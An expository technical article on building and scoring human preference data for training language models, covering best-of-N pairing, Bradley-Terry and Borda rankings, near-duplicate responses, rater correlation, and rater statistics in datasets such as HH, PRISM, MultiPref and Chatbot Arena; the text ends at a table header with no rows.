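A common way to build preference data is to sample N responses, have a judge pick the best, and pair it with either the worst or a random other response. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* that a larger N widens the margins between paired responses but lowers connectivity, because the winners cluster at the top and few comparisons involve two middling responses. They recommend a larger N when preference labels are scarce and a smaller N when labels are plentiful. If the judge never errs, the better response wins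 every comparison, and a Bradley-Terry fit with unrestricted rewards has no finite solution.

### Missing links and infinite rewards

Random pairing can also leave too little data to score some responses when comparisons are sparse. In the earlier design with 500 responses and 1,000 comparisons, about nine responses will appear in no comparison, so neither method can score them. If the responses are evenly matched, about 58 others will win every comparison they appear in, and another 58 will lose every one. Neither group has finite Bradley-Terry rewards. Their win fractions are finite, at 1 and 0, but an unbeaten response with one comparison gets the same win fraction as one with six.

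A global ranking needs a chain of comparisons between any two responses. According to Fang and colleagues, random pairing starts to provide these chains when each pair of m responses has about a log(m)/m chance of being compared. For 500 responses, this is 1.2% of pairs, or roughly 1,550 comparisons. Even then, the data may fail Ford's test for finite rewards, which also depends on which responses won.

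The usual remedy is a penalty on large rewards, which Fang and colleagues note is equivalent to assuming in advance that rewards are probably near zero. The penalty preserves the Borda order when pairs are sampled evenly, but it can undo the adjustment for opponents when they are not. As before, the penalty adds a term c × r(y) to the condition at the minimum, where c sets the penalty's strength. When c is large, all the rewards are close to zero and every predicted win rate is close to one half, so each reward is roughly proportional to wins minus losses. In the four-response example, W has 370 more wins than losses and S has 370 fewer, so a strong penalty puts W above S.

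Whether a penalty is strong depends on the amount of data. Suppose the penalty is half the sum of squared rewards (c = 1), added to the total loss. With 1,900 comparisons, it has little effect. With the same proportions but fewer than about 72 comparisons, the expected results would put W ahead. If raters never compared S with W, the penalty would centre each of the two separate pairs on zero, giving W the same reward as T. The developer would get a complete, finite ranking, but couldn't tell from it that the penalty had determined the order between the two models' answers.

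### Correcting the win count

Borda can be repaired without assuming a Bradley-Terry model. If the developer knows the chance q(y, z) that a given comparison involves y and z, each win can count in inverse proportion to that chance:

estimated Borda score of y = Σ [1 / q(y, z)] / ((m − 1) × N)

The sum runs over the comparisons that y won, and N is the total number of comparisons. On average, this gives y's win rate with every opponent counting equally. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) also weights opponents equally in its Borda scores.

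The method needs every pair to have some chance of being compared. In the original four-response design, S never meets V and W never meets T, and reweighting cannot correct for pairs that are never compared. Weighting each observed rival equally gives S and W 0.50 each. If the developer adds 100 comparisons of each of the three missing pairs, the raw win fractions are still in the wrong order, at 0.37 for S and 0.63 for W. The reweighted scores are then 0.63 for S and 0.37 for W, which match the true Borda scores.

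Reweighting adds noise because a few rare comparisons count as much as many common ones. S appears in 1,100 comparisons in the extended design, and its reweighted score has a standard error of 0.019. If those comparisons were spread evenly over its three rivals, the standard error would be 0.012, so the uneven design needs about 2.4 times as many comparisons for the same precision. A developer who has not recorded how the pairs were chosen must also estimate the weights.

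Bradley-Terry can correct for different opponents using a sparse chain of comparisons if its formula holds for the pairs that nobody compared. Reweighted Borda gives the right averages whatever the raters' preferences are, but only if the developer samples every pair with a known, positive probability.

### Near-duplicate responses

Even when a design gives every listed response equal weight, an answer listed in several versions gets extra weight as an opponent. Halpern and colleagues expect this to be common, because a language model's samples tend to be versions of a few answers, with differences in wording, order or length. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) uses the same connection in the other direction, reproducing the effect of uneven sampling by replacing a frequently sampled candidate with several identical copies.

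Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) show in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that adding a single copy of a response can change the winner. Their proof uses three responses and three groups of raters, with the same pattern of preferences as the paper's later experiment on descriptions of Paris. If we label the responses with the experiment's topics, 64% of raters prefer romance to art, 64% prefer art to food, and 55% prefer food to romance.

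| Response | Borda score, three responses | Borda score after copying food |
|---|---|---|
| Romance | 0.545 | 0.513 |
| Art | 0.500 | 0.547 |
| Food | 0.455 | 0.470 |

Art does well against food and romance does badly against it, so adding a second food answer raises art's Borda score and lowers romance's. Art moves into first place even though no rater's preferences have changed. A Bradley-Terry model fitted with the usual penalty ranks the responses in the same order as Borda, so its winner changes too.

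Procaccia and colleagues define the property that the standard method lacks. When a response very similar to an existing one is added, the two should get nearly equal rewards, and all other rewards should stay nearly unchanged. They achieve this by giving each response y a weight w(y), which is the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to y than to any other response on the list. They measure distances between embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent each text. They then multiply the loss for each comparison of y with z by w(y) × w(z), and the penalty on y's reward by w(y).

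They illustrate the weights with points in a unit square. Responses at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1) have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-duplicate of the last one at (0.9, 1) reduces the first two weights to 0.34 and 0.24. The two similar responses have a combined weight of 0.42, only slightly more than the original had alone. The original keeps 0.025 and the near-duplicate gets 0.395, but this uneven split matters little because raters treat the two almost alike.

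The weighted fit ranks responses by Σ w(z) P(y over z), their average win rate against opponents drawn according to the weights. This is still a Borda ranking, but the opponents are spread over the space of possible answers instead of over the answers the model happened to generate. If the two food answers share the weight that one had before, romance returns to first place.

In the Paris experiment, the language model GPT-4o mini wrote the descriptions and simulated the raters. There were two datasets of 1,000 comparisons each. The first covered romance, art and food, and the second added restaurants, a near-duplicate of food. A standard reward model gave romance the highest average reward on the first dataset and art the highest on the second. With the weighted loss, the average rewards for the three original topics hardly changed between the datasets. The raters were simulated and the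 topics were unusually distinct, and Procaccia and colleagues say that the experiment doesn't show how often duplicates cause trouble in practice.

The weighted method also depends on choices that raters don't make. Halpern and colleagues point out that its guarantee holds only relative to a chosen embedding, distance measure and space of possible responses. Two answers that differ only by the word "not" may be close together in an embedding even though a rater sees them as very different. Counting common answers more heavily is not always a mistake. A developer who wants responses that beat what the current model usually writes should draw opponents from that model, including repetitions. The weights are necessary if the ranking should stay the same however many paraphrases the model produces.

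## What one, two or many comparisons per rater can reveal

Suppose a developer can pay for 1,000 comparisons and has decided how to choose the opponents. Having 1,000 raters make one comparison each would estimate a Borda score much more accurately than having 50 raters make 20 each. But single answers don't show how one person's judgements are related, and some questions about disagreement depend on that.

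### One answer is an unbiased estimate

Pick a rater at random from the population and, separately, pick a rival z for response y from the stated distribution D. Let X be 1 if the rater chooses y and 0 otherwise. For a given rival, the average of X over raters is P(y over z). Averaging over rivals too gives

E[X] = Σ D(z) P(y over z) = Borda score of y

So a single answer is an unbiased, though very noisy, estimate of the population's Borda score. The average of many answers is also unbiased, however many come from each rater. This holds even if the number of comparisons that include y is random, as long as y appears at least once.

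A full ranking from each rater would only make the estimate more precise. Let b(i) be rater i's personal Borda score for y, the chance that this rater prefers y to a random rival. The population's score, b, is the average of b(i) over raters. A full ranking gives b(i) exactly. A single comparison with a random rival gives 1 with probability b(i) and 0 otherwise, so its average is also b(i). In the running example, answer B beats one of its two rivals for 51% of raters and both for the other 49%. The personal scores are therefore 0.5 and 1, and their average over raters is 0.745, as before.

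### Why twenty answers from one person count for less

Now let n raters each judge y against d rivals, drawing a new rival each time. Any single answer has variance b(1 − b). Answers from different raters are independent. Two answers from the same rater both depend on b(i), so their covariance is the variance of b(i) across raters. Dividing by the variance of one answer gives the rater correlation:

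ρ = Var(b(i)) / (b(1 − b))

The total number of wins is a sum of nd answers. Its variance contains nd terms of size b(1 − b), one per answer, and nd(d − 1) terms of size ρb(1 − b), one for each ordered pair of answers from the same rater. Dividing by (nd)² gives

variance of the win fraction = b(1 − b)/(nd) × [1 + (d − 1)ρ]

Survey statisticians call the term in brackets the design effect. With one comparison per rater it equals 1, so the developer doesn't need to know ρ. The table shows several ways to divide 1,000 comparisons among raters when b = 0.5 and ρ = 0.3.

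| Raters | Comparisons each | Design effect | Standard error | Worth in independent comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.016 | 1,000 |
| 500 | 2 | 1.3 | 0.018 | 769 |
| 200 | 5 | 2.2 | 0.023 | 455 |
| 50 | 20 | 6.7 | 0.041 | 149 |
| 10 | 100 | 30.7 | 0.088 | 33 |

With 50 raters, the last column cannot exceed n/ρ, or about 167, however many questions each rater answers. A complete ranking from one person counts as much as 1/ρ single answers from different people, which is 3.3 here.

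The correlation ρ differs between responses. In the running example, the first group always chooses A and the second group never does, so ρ is 1 for A, and asking the same person a second question about A adds no information. For B, ρ is 0.33.

With a fixed number of comparisons, variance is lowest when each rater gives one, but recruiting raters also costs money. If recruiting and training one rater costs as much as c comparisons, the variance for a given budget is smallest at d = √(c(1 − ρ)/ρ) comparisons per rater. With c = 10 and ρ = 0.3, that is about five.

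On a long list, a rater rarely sees the same response twice. If pairs are drawn at random from m responses, each comparison includes y with probability 2/m, and the design effect for y's score is roughly 1 + (d − 1)(2/m)ρ. With 500 responses and 20 comparisons per rater, it is only 1.02. But this figure leaves out errors that responses share. If the 50 raters like long answers more than the population does, they will overrate all the long answers. A reward model learns from such shared features, and every comparison between a long and a short answer gives evidence about the preference for length, so the design effect for that preference can be close to the full 6.7.

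### The Bradley-Terry fit has the same problem

A pooled Bradley-Terry fit matches predicted wins to observed wins, so if a small panel's tastes raise a response's win count, they also raise its reward. When every pair is compared equally often, the fit makes the same ranking errors as Borda. If the responses are also evenly matched, the error in each response's reward is, to a first approximation, proportional to the error in its win count, and the design effect is the same for rewards and win counts.

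The usual standard error formulas make this hard to notice, because the Bradley-Terry likelihood treats all comparisons as independent. With 50 raters making 20 comparisons each, the formula would give the standard error for 1,000 independent answers, which is too small by a factor of 2.6. A nominal 95% confidence interval would contain the true value only about 55% of the time. One remedy is to resample whole raters instead of single comparisons and refit the model each time, which requires a dataset that records which answers came from the same person.

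### A guarantee that stops improving

Gölz and colleagues prove a bound on the error of the win fraction that allows any correlation between one rater's answers. With probability at least 1 − δ, every response's error is at most a constant times

√( log(m/δ) / (n × min(1, dμ²)) ) + m log(m/δ) / (nμ)

Here μ is the chance that a single draw picks the least common response. One rater can expect to judge a given rare pair roughly dμ² times. While dμ² is below 1, doubling the comparisons per rater reduces the first term as much as doubling the number of raters. Once d reaches 1/μ², further comparisons from the same people do not improve the bound. The second term doesn't contain d, so only more raters can shrink it.

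The reason for the ceiling is clearest for a single pair. In the proof, a rater who meets the pair k times gives the same answer every time, so that person adds either k wins or none. If each comparison has probability q of being this pair, the variance of the observed win rate is approximately

p(1 − p) × (1 − q + dq) / (ndq)

where p is the true preference probability. For large d this approaches p(1 − p)/n. However long the questionnaire, n consistent people have only n opinions about one pair.

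With m equally likely responses, 1/μ² is m², which is 9 for three responses, 100 for ten and 250,000 for 500. In practice the benefit can fade much earlier. With ten responses and ρ = 0.3, the design effect for a Borda score reaches 2 at about 18 comparisons per rater, which halves the value of the comparisons. The bound is looser because the proof controls each pair separately and then adds the errors.

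### What answers to single questions can reveal about welfare

A Borda score measures how often a response wins, but a developer may want to know how much people gain from it. Ge and colleagues show that one comparison per rater can be enough to learn this too, if preferences have a particular structure.

In this model, each response to a prompt has an embedding of k numbers, called features. Each rater has a type, which is a list of k weights whose squares add up to 1. The rater's utility for a response is the sum of each feature times its weight, and the rater chooses the response with the higher utility. A given rater's choice between responses y and z therefore depends only on the direction of the difference between their embeddings.

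In this model, a response's average utility equals its features weighted by the average type, so a developer who knows the average type can compute the average utility of any response. To estimate the average type, the developer asks each rater one question in a random direction q, and records q if the rater prefers the response in that direction and zero otherwise. Records from raters of type θ average c × θ, where c is a known constant, because the questions are random and only θ affects which directions are recorded. Dividing the average over all raters by c therefore estimates the average type.

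Suppose the two features are humour and detail. Sixty per cent of raters care only about humour and 40% only about detail, so the average type is (0.6, 0.4). Response y has features (1, 0) and z has (0.9, 1). The first group prefers y by 0.1, and the second prefers z by 1. Most raters therefore choose y, which gives it the higher Borda score when these are the only two responses. But y's average utility is 0.60, against 0.94 for z. Raters' answers to other questions supply the missing information, which is how much weight the population gives to detail.

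A pooled Bradley-Terry model with a linear reward would also rank z first in this setting. When the model's loss is at its minimum, the average of q times the predicted win rate equals the average of q times the actual win rate. By the same symmetry, the first average points along the model's reward weights and the second along the average type, so the reward weights point along the average type. This differs from the Borda ranking on a fixed list because the model has one weight per feature instead of a separately fitted reward for each response.

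The number of raters needed grows in proportion to k/ε², where ε is the permitted error in the average type. If every embedding has length at most 1, the response the developer selects is then within 2ε of the best average utility. Ge and colleagues extend the result to raters who answer noisily, each following an individual Bradley-Terry model, but the constant c is smaller. With two features and a reward equal to utility, c falls from 0.32 to 0.12, so the same precision requires at least seven times as many raters.

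### Two answers from the same person reveal the spread

Ge and colleagues consider a population in which half the raters have one type and the other half have its opposite. Every response then has an average utility of zero, but some responses divide the raters sharply and others leave them all almost indifferent. Every question splits the population 50–50 whatever the two types are, so collecting one answer per rater cannot show which responses are divisive, however many raters answer.

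Linking two answers from the same rater solves this. Suppose that in one population, half the raters love humour, half hate it, and nobody cares about detail. In another, half love detail, half hate it, and nobody cares about humour. Each rater answers two questions, which compare responses along the directions (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), where the first coordinate is humour and the second is detail. Each question gets 50% yes answers in both populations, but half of the first population says yes to both questions, while nobody in the second does.

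The general method multiplies the two question vectors together whenever a rater says yes to both. Because the questions are independent, the average for one rater is c² times the product of that rater's type with itself. Averaging over raters gives the second moment of the types, from which a developer can calculate how much utilities vary for any response. With k features, the number of raters needed again grows roughly as k/ε². If the developer wants to maximise average utility minus a penalty for its standard deviation, the guaranteed error is proportional to √ε, so halving it takes sixteen times as many raters.

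Two comparisons per rater identify the whole distribution of types. Single answers determine all the odd moments, such as the average and the skew, but not the even moments, because opposite types cancel out. Every even moment is an average of products of odd-degree terms, and two answers from each rater determine that average.

This result assumes unlimited data. For the fourth moment, with k features, the bound on the number of raters grows as k² if each rater answers four questions, but as (k + 1)¹⁴ if each answers two. With ten features, those factors are 100 and about 380 trillion. These are upper bounds, so the true requirement may be much lower, but the theorem alone doesn't justify planning a study around two answers per person.

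A graded answer can replace the second comparison. Suppose each rater says only whether their preference for y exceeds some threshold. One such answer per rater identifies the average and spread of preferences for any threshold between 0 and 1, and the entire distribution for almost every threshold. In the example, half of the raters in the population that disagrees about humour report a strong preference for the funnier response, but nobody in the other population does. Ge and colleagues give no sample size for this method. They also have no bound on the noise added near certain thresholds, where the calculation divides by a number close to zero.

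### Why average reward can be impossible to learn

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) appear to reach the opposite conclusion in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*. They prove that no method can learn the ranking by average reward from anonymous comparisons, even for two responses and two types of rater. A method learns the ranking, in their sense, if it does better than chance with a sample size that may depend on the average rewards but not on how rewards vary between people.

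The proof starts with any population and multiplies everyone's rewards by a large number γ. It then adds enough indifferent people that the original raters make up only 1/γ of the total. The average rewards haven't changed, but indifferent people now supply nearly all the answers. If everyone's reward for y was originally 1 higher than for z, y would win 73% of comparisons. With γ = 100, it wins 50.5%, and with γ = 1,000 only 50.05%. As γ grows, the data approach coin tosses, whichever ranking was correct. From those same coin tosses, a successful method would have to return each possible ranking with a probability greater than one divided by the number of rankings. Those probabilities would add up to more than 1, which is impossible.

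More data may not help the developer, even though 50.05% is more than half, because some different populations give exactly the same anonymous data. Halpern and colleagues explain this for any choice model in which win probability is not a linear function of the reward gap. The figures below assume that each rater follows a Bradley-Terry model.

| Population | Share of all comparisons won by y | Average reward gap, y minus z |
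|---|---|---|
| Everyone chooses y 50% of the time | 50% | 0 |
| One quarter choose y 95% of the time, the rest 35% | 50% | +0.27 |
| One quarter choose y 5% of the time, the rest 65% | 50% | −0.27 |

Borda and Bradley-Terry both produce a tie in all three cases, and no other method could do better from these data. Shirali and colleagues prove a related result, that no estimator that minimises a sum of losses over anonymous comparisons can consistently estimate the variance of the reward gap. Nearly all training minimises such a sum.

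Even perfect knowledge of a rater's choices would not reveal the absolute level of that rater's rewards, because adding a constant to all of them changes none of the choices. A developer can still rank responses by average reward, since the constant shifts every response's average equally. But the developer cannot tell from choices alone which rater is worst off, and so cannot use them to apply a rule that tries to help that rater.

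### Remedies that use information about raters

Shirali and colleagues first propose linking pairs of answers by the same person. They train a model to predict the chance that one rater would give both answers in a pair. J₁ is the predicted chance that a rater would choose y over z on two independent occasions, and J₂ is the predicted chance that the rater would choose y the first time and z the second. The variance between raters in their chance of choosing y is then J₁ − (J₁ + J₂)². Dividing this by the squared slope of the logistic function gives the approximate variance of the reward gap, which they use to correct direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains the language model on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model.

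This improvement is only approximate. In the table, J₁ is 0.25 for the first population and 0.3175 for the other two. From two linked answers, we can tell that the second and third populations are divided, but not which gains more from y. A third answer would distinguish them, because 24.7% of raters in the second population would choose y three times, compared with 20.6% in the third. However, no fixed number of answers about one pair is enough for every population.

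The correction did help in a simulation with 40 possible responses arranged in a circle and three equally common types, each with a different ideal response. Standard DPO favoured the middle type's ideal, although responses near the other two ideals had the highest average reward. The corrected version favoured those two ideals, and favoured them more strongly when the researchers increased the correction beyond its theoretical value.

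A second, exact remedy is for the developer to get an answer from every type of rater on every pair and train only on pairs where all types agree. If there are U equally common types that follow Bradley-Terry models, the probability that y wins a unanimous comparison is the logistic function of U times the average reward gap. For example, the second population can be treated as four types, one that chooses y 95% of the time and three that choose it 35% of the time. All four choose y 4.1% of the time and all choose z 1.4% of the time, so y wins 75% of the unanimous comparisons, which correctly indicates a positive average gap. In the third population, y would win 25% of them.

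This method discards about 95% of the comparisons in the example. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, any loss that trains the policy directly and finds the best policy in the limit must ignore every comparison on which the types disagree.

They also tested the method by fine-tuning Meta's language model Llama-3-8B on conversations relabelled by three simulated types who preferred long, short or medium-length text. Agreement with the true average reward rose from 89.6% to 93.9% for reward models and from 67.4% to 71.7% for DPO. However, the test did not measure the method's main drawback, the loss of training pairs to disagreement, because the researchers drew new answers for each pair until the three types agreed.

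A developer can avoid the waste by fitting a separate reward model for each type, averaging the models and relabeling the data with the average, provided there are enough comparisons from each type.

### Which assumptions decide the matter

Ge and colleagues can learn average utility from anonymous answers because their model rules out the populations used in Shirali and colleagues' proof. All types have length 1, so nobody can care a thousand times as much as anybody else or be indifferent to everything. A rater who gives more weight to humour must give less to something else.

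The linear model also connects answers about different responses. If the developer could ask only about y and z in the humour example, raters who cared greatly about detail would be indistinguishable from those who cared slightly. Questions in every direction reveal the difference. Shirali and colleagues instead let each response on the list have any reward, so answers about other pairs may give no information about the size of the gap between y and z.

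Neither result describes real data exactly. Raters are unlikely to all have the same total strength of feeling about an embedding's features, and fixing the length at 1 is partly a moral decision to give each person's preferences the same overall scale. Developers also cannot easily produce responses that differ in any direction they choose, and Ge and colleagues leave learning from a restricted set of questions as an open problem. But assuming that raters can be arbitrarily indifferent or intense is extreme too. If a developer can justify some limit on how much intensity varies, anonymous comparisons become more informative, though the ranking may still be uncertain.

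### Raters who answer more often than others

Raters rarely contribute equal numbers of comparisons. Suppose 90 people judge a response twice each, and each has a personal Borda score of 0.45 for it. Another ten people judge it 82 times each, and each has a score of 0.70. The average over people is 0.475, so the response usually loses. The average over the 1,000 comparisons is 0.655, so it appears to usually win, because a tenth of the raters made 82% of the comparisons.

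In general, counting every comparison equally shifts the expected score by the covariance between how many comparisons raters give and how they judge, divided by the average number of comparisons per rater. To remove this bias, a developer can average the raters' individual win fractions. For a Bradley-Terry model, the developer divides the loss on each comparison by the number of comparisons its rater gave. This weights raters equally overall, but on a long list each response may still be compared by a different mix of raters.

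Equal weight per rater can also be more precise. Suppose that activity is unrelated to opinion and ρ is 0.3. With the same 90 light and ten heavy raters, equal weight per comparison gives the precision of 48 independent answers, because the estimate depends so heavily on ten people. Equal weight per rater gives the precision of 162. The most precise weights are proportional to d/(1 + (d − 1)ρ). They give each heavy rater about twice the weight of a light one and raise the figure to 171. When raters hardly differ, more of the noise comes from individual answers, and equal weight per comparison is more precise. With ρ = 0.02, it gives the precision of 429 independent answers, while equal weight per rater gives only 216.

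How much each person's opinion should count is a separate question from precision. Shirali and colleagues argue that giving people unequal weight needs a strong justification. A company might have one if, for instance, it wants its model to suit its heaviest users. But it should choose those weights deliberately rather than let them depend on who had time to give the most comparisons.

### Raters who do not get their pairs at random

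The proof of unbiasedness also requires that raters be chosen independently of pairs. This condition fails if a company sends medical questions to doctors, raters pick their own tasks, or people skip comparisons they find unpleasant.

In the running example, suppose the developer compares all three pairs equally often, but the first group, the 51% of people who put A first, makes 80% of the comparisons that include A. A's win fraction then rises from 0.51 to 0.80 and B's falls from 0.745 to 0.60, so A moves into first place. Bradley-Terry gives the same order because each pair has the same number of comparisons.

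If the developer knows the groups, weights can correct the bias. Each answer about A from the first group gets a weight of 0.51/0.80, and each answer from the second group gets 0.49/0.20. The weighted win rate is 0.51 again. As with uneven opponents, this works only if every group judges every pair at least sometimes, and a few people may end up with large weights. Weighting also corrects only for differences that the developer has recorded, so the bias remains if people choose tasks partly because of opinions missing from their profiles.

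Even when raters are assigned at random, the developer must choose how often each option appears as a rival. Shirali and colleagues tested how much that choice matters, using estimated rewards for the answer options in 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions. Changing these frequencies could alter the Borda ranking for 306 questions and the top option for 136. For half of the 306, it was enough to move less than 23% of the probability away from a uniform distribution.

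## How many comparisons raters give in real datasets

Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors vote between the answers of two anonymous language models, comes close to one comparison per rater. In most other well-known preference datasets, raters give anywhere from about 20 comparisons to more than 1,000, but each response usually gets few judgements.

Six datasets illustrate the main designs. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people wrote their own prompts and scored the replies of 21 models on a slider. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) presents Community Alignment, whose raters in five countries picked the best of four responses, and also gives figures for HH, Anthropic's early dataset. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) presents a professionally labelled set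 whose raters were specialists such as software engineers and science graduates. Two papers that reuse MultiPref count its raters differently, with 227 in *ResponseRank* (2025) and 189 in *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The Chatbot Arena figures come from its public log, which Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*.

| Dataset | Raters | Comparisons per rater | Raters per comparison | Responses compared | Rater identifiers | Borda score for each response? |
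|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH | 115 | about 1,470 (mean) | 1 | 2 | No | No, only 0 or 1 |
| PRISM | 1,500 | 19 (median) | 1 | Up to 4, then 2 | Yes | Only for one rater |
| MultiPref | 189 or 227 | 184–221 (mean) | 4 | 2 | Yes | Only against one rival |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | 67 (median) | 10 or more for 2,582 prompts | 4 | Yes | No, raters name only a favourite |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | over 6,400 | roughly 20–30 (mean) | 3–5 | 2 | Not described | Only against one rival |
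| Chatbot Arena, 2023–24 | 491,867 | 3.7 (mean) | 1 | 2 | Network address | No, only 0 or 1, and no text |

In PRISM and Community Alignment, the mean number of comparisons per rater (18 and 65) is slightly below the median. A small group of very active raters would have pulled the mean well above it. (*MixDPO* counts 3,196 raters in Community Alignment, fewer than its creators report.)

Participation in Chatbot Arena is much more uneven. On pairs of models whose versions never changed, Chen and colleagues find that the most active 1% of voter identifiers cast 22% of the votes, while the other 99% averaged about 2.5 votes each. The average vote comes from an identifier with at least 14 votes. If the rater correlation were 0.3, the design effect for a preference that every vote bears on, such as a taste for long answers, would be at least 4.9, compared with about 1.7 if everybody voted equally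 often. Identifiers follow network addresses, so colleagues in one office may look like one heavy voter, and a person who votes at home and at work may look like two.

The average number of votes per user has stayed low as the site has grown. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) reported about 240,000 votes from over 90,000 users by January 2024, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) counted more than three million votes on the site, by then renamed LMArena. Commercial chatbots probably also collect few comparisons per user. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, describe a comparison mode in ChatGPT that occasionally shows users two responses and has them pick the better one.

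### Scoring a single response from the raw labels

In HH, each response appears in one comparison with one label, so its win fraction is 0 or 1. A reward model has to learn any finer distinction from similar responses to other prompts. MultiPref and HelpSteer3-Preference have several raters per pair, which makes the estimate of that pair's preference probability more precise but doesn't compare either response with any others.

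In PRISM, a rater scores more responses, up to four in the opening turn of a conversation. These scores give up to six pairwise comparisons and show how many of the others each response beats. But that count is a Borda score for only one person, who also wrote the prompt. People who choose to ask about a subject may judge the answers differently from the wider population.

Community Alignment has the most raters on a single prompt, but each rater names only a favourite. Choosing a favourite out of four gives only three of the six pairwise comparisons, and the missing ones can change the ranking. If the raters in the running example named only their favourites, 51% would choose A and 49% would choose B. Counting each favourite as a win over the other two options gives A a win fraction of 0.675 and B 0.658, although B's Borda score is much higher. A Bradley-Terry fit also puts A just ahead.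 The favourites don't show that everyone who prefers A ranks B second, while everyone who prefers B ranks A last.

The responses compared in Community Alignment are also unusual. In the opening turn, one model writes three of the four responses together, with an instruction to make them differ. The fourth is an ordinary response from a Llama model. Any Borda score from these data would measure how often a response is preferred to others in that deliberately varied mix.

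Chatbot Arena is more useful for scoring whole models, each of which had about 8,000 votes by early 2024. But its organisers paired similar models more often, so raw win fractions are affected by unequal opponents. In Compar:IA, the French government's arena, 72% of the votes that name a winner come from randomly drawn pairs of models, according to *What Wins a Vote?* (2026). Another 19% come from pairs that users chose, and 8% from pairs that deliberately match a large model with a small one. A developer who wants Borda scores for the models could start with the random pairs.

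In Chatbot Arena, 19% of votes are ties and 17% are marked "both are bad". Chen and colleagues find that the "both are bad" share rose by 1.7 percentage points a month with the models held fixed. The stronger model's share of votes with a winner showed no trend in 2024. If a developer counted "both are bad" as half a win for each model, the models' win fractions would drift towards one half even though raters who chose a winner were choosing as before.

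### How often raters disagree

Zhang, Wang and colleagues examined individual labels from MultiPref and from HelpSteer2, an earlier professionally labelled set. They call a pair diverging if raters disagree about which response is better, unless all of them express only slight preferences or ties. 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverge. At least two raters strongly prefer opposite responses in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

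Weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2. The researchers examined 100 diverging pairs from each set and found that length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref pairs and 44% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, while errors in the responses played a part in 14% and 24%. Most disagreement therefore seems to involve taste or an ambiguous prompt, but the study does not test whether individual raters are consistent in their tastes.

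HelpSteer3-Preference reports a kappa of 0.89, but Wang and colleagues calculate it after keeping only the three labels that agree most on each pair and dropping pairs where even those three differ widely. This selection can create agreement. If five raters choose between two responses by tossing coins, at least three of them will always agree. The kappa describes the cleaned labels, so we can't use it to work out how often the original raters disagreed.

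*Whose Gold?* notes that the standard HelpSteer2 release also hides disagreement, because it contains averaged scores and no rater identifiers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues later released the individual labels, including those for pairs HelpSteer2's creators had left out because raters disagreed too much.

*Whose Gold?* finds that crowdworkers and experts often disagree about individual items in MultiPref, yet replacing one group's labels with the other's doesn't change the ranking of the six models. Each model's average covers thousands of items, so disagreements in opposite directions can cancel out. A stable leaderboard is therefore weak evidence that the scores of individual responses are stable.

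The choice of responses also limits how much disagreement raters can express. Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people and found that they differed widely in the values they preferred in a chatbot's answers. They then used ordinary sampling to draw sets of four answers from each of 21 models. In 60–80% of cases, the set had no answer that favoured tradition, or none that favoured economic and physical security. Raters who want such an answer can only choose among the others, so a dataset built this way may understate how much people differ.

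Since no two people in PRISM rate the same response, Kirk and colleagues studied preferences between models instead. They drew panels of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people and selected the model each panel rated highest on average. Smaller panels were more likely to select a model that the wider population liked less. Panels of 100 American men also made worse choices for the American sample as a whole than mixed panels of 100 did. The most popular model in that sample was a person's first choice only 45% of the time.

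### A plausible range for the rater correlation

None of these dataset papers reports a rater correlation. Researchers could estimate one for a feature such as length from MultiPref or Community Alignment, because rater identifiers in both datasets link many comparisons by the same person.

The nearest published measure is in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026). It compares the variation in each person's PluriHarms ratings within a theme to a random baseline for that person. Most people vary less than their baseline, and the amount differs gradually from person to person, with no separate group of careless raters. This shows some consistency, but the rater correlation also depends on how much people differ from each other.

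Agreement between raters on the same pair limits how high the rater correlation can be. Some of the variation in answers comes from the pairs, because some are more one-sided than others, and that part can't also come from differences between raters. For evenly matched responses, the rater correlation can't exceed one minus the agreement. MultiPref's kappa of 0.27 therefore suggests a limit of roughly 0.7, which rules out very little.

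The next table applies the earlier design effect, 1 + (d − 1)ρ, with three possible values of the correlation ρ, for a preference that every comparison bears on. The calculations assume that raters contribute equally and use the higher count of MultiPref raters.

| Dataset | Comparisons | Worth if ρ = 0.02 | Worth if ρ = 0.1 | Worth if ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH | 169,352 | 5,600 | 1,100 | 380 |
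| PRISM | 27,172 | 20,200 | 10,000 | 4,400 |
| MultiPref | 41,844 | 9,000 | 2,200 | 750 |
| Community Alignment | 233,319 | 102,600 | 31,600 | 11,600 |

HH has six times as many comparisons as PRISM, but it is less useful for this purpose when the correlation exceeds about 0.004.

### Borrowing strength from similar raters

If a developer keeps rater identifiers, a reward model can score the same response differently for different people. But most people give too few comparisons to train a separate model for each of them. *CoPL* (Choi, Cho and colleagues, 2025) uses collaborative filtering, which shops use to recommend products that similar customers bought.

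CoPL first builds a network that links each rater to the responses they chose and the ones they rejected, using a different kind of link for each. It gives every rater and response a list of numbers, then repeatedly updates each list using the lists of its neighbours in the network. Two raters who never judged the same pair can end up with similar lists if other raters connect them. A language model then reads each response and predicts its score, and the rater's list determines which of eight small sets of extra weights the model uses.

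The researchers tested this with 10,000 simulated raters and 25,993 pairs. In one version, half the raters valued helpfulness and half valued honesty, and each judged eight pairs. Another version had four groups and 16 judgements per rater. The table gives accuracy on new pairs for the smaller of two language models. The last column is a benchmark that uses each rater's known group to train a separate model for each group on complete labels.

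| Simulated raters | One pooled model | CoPL | Separate model for each known group |
|---|---|---|---|
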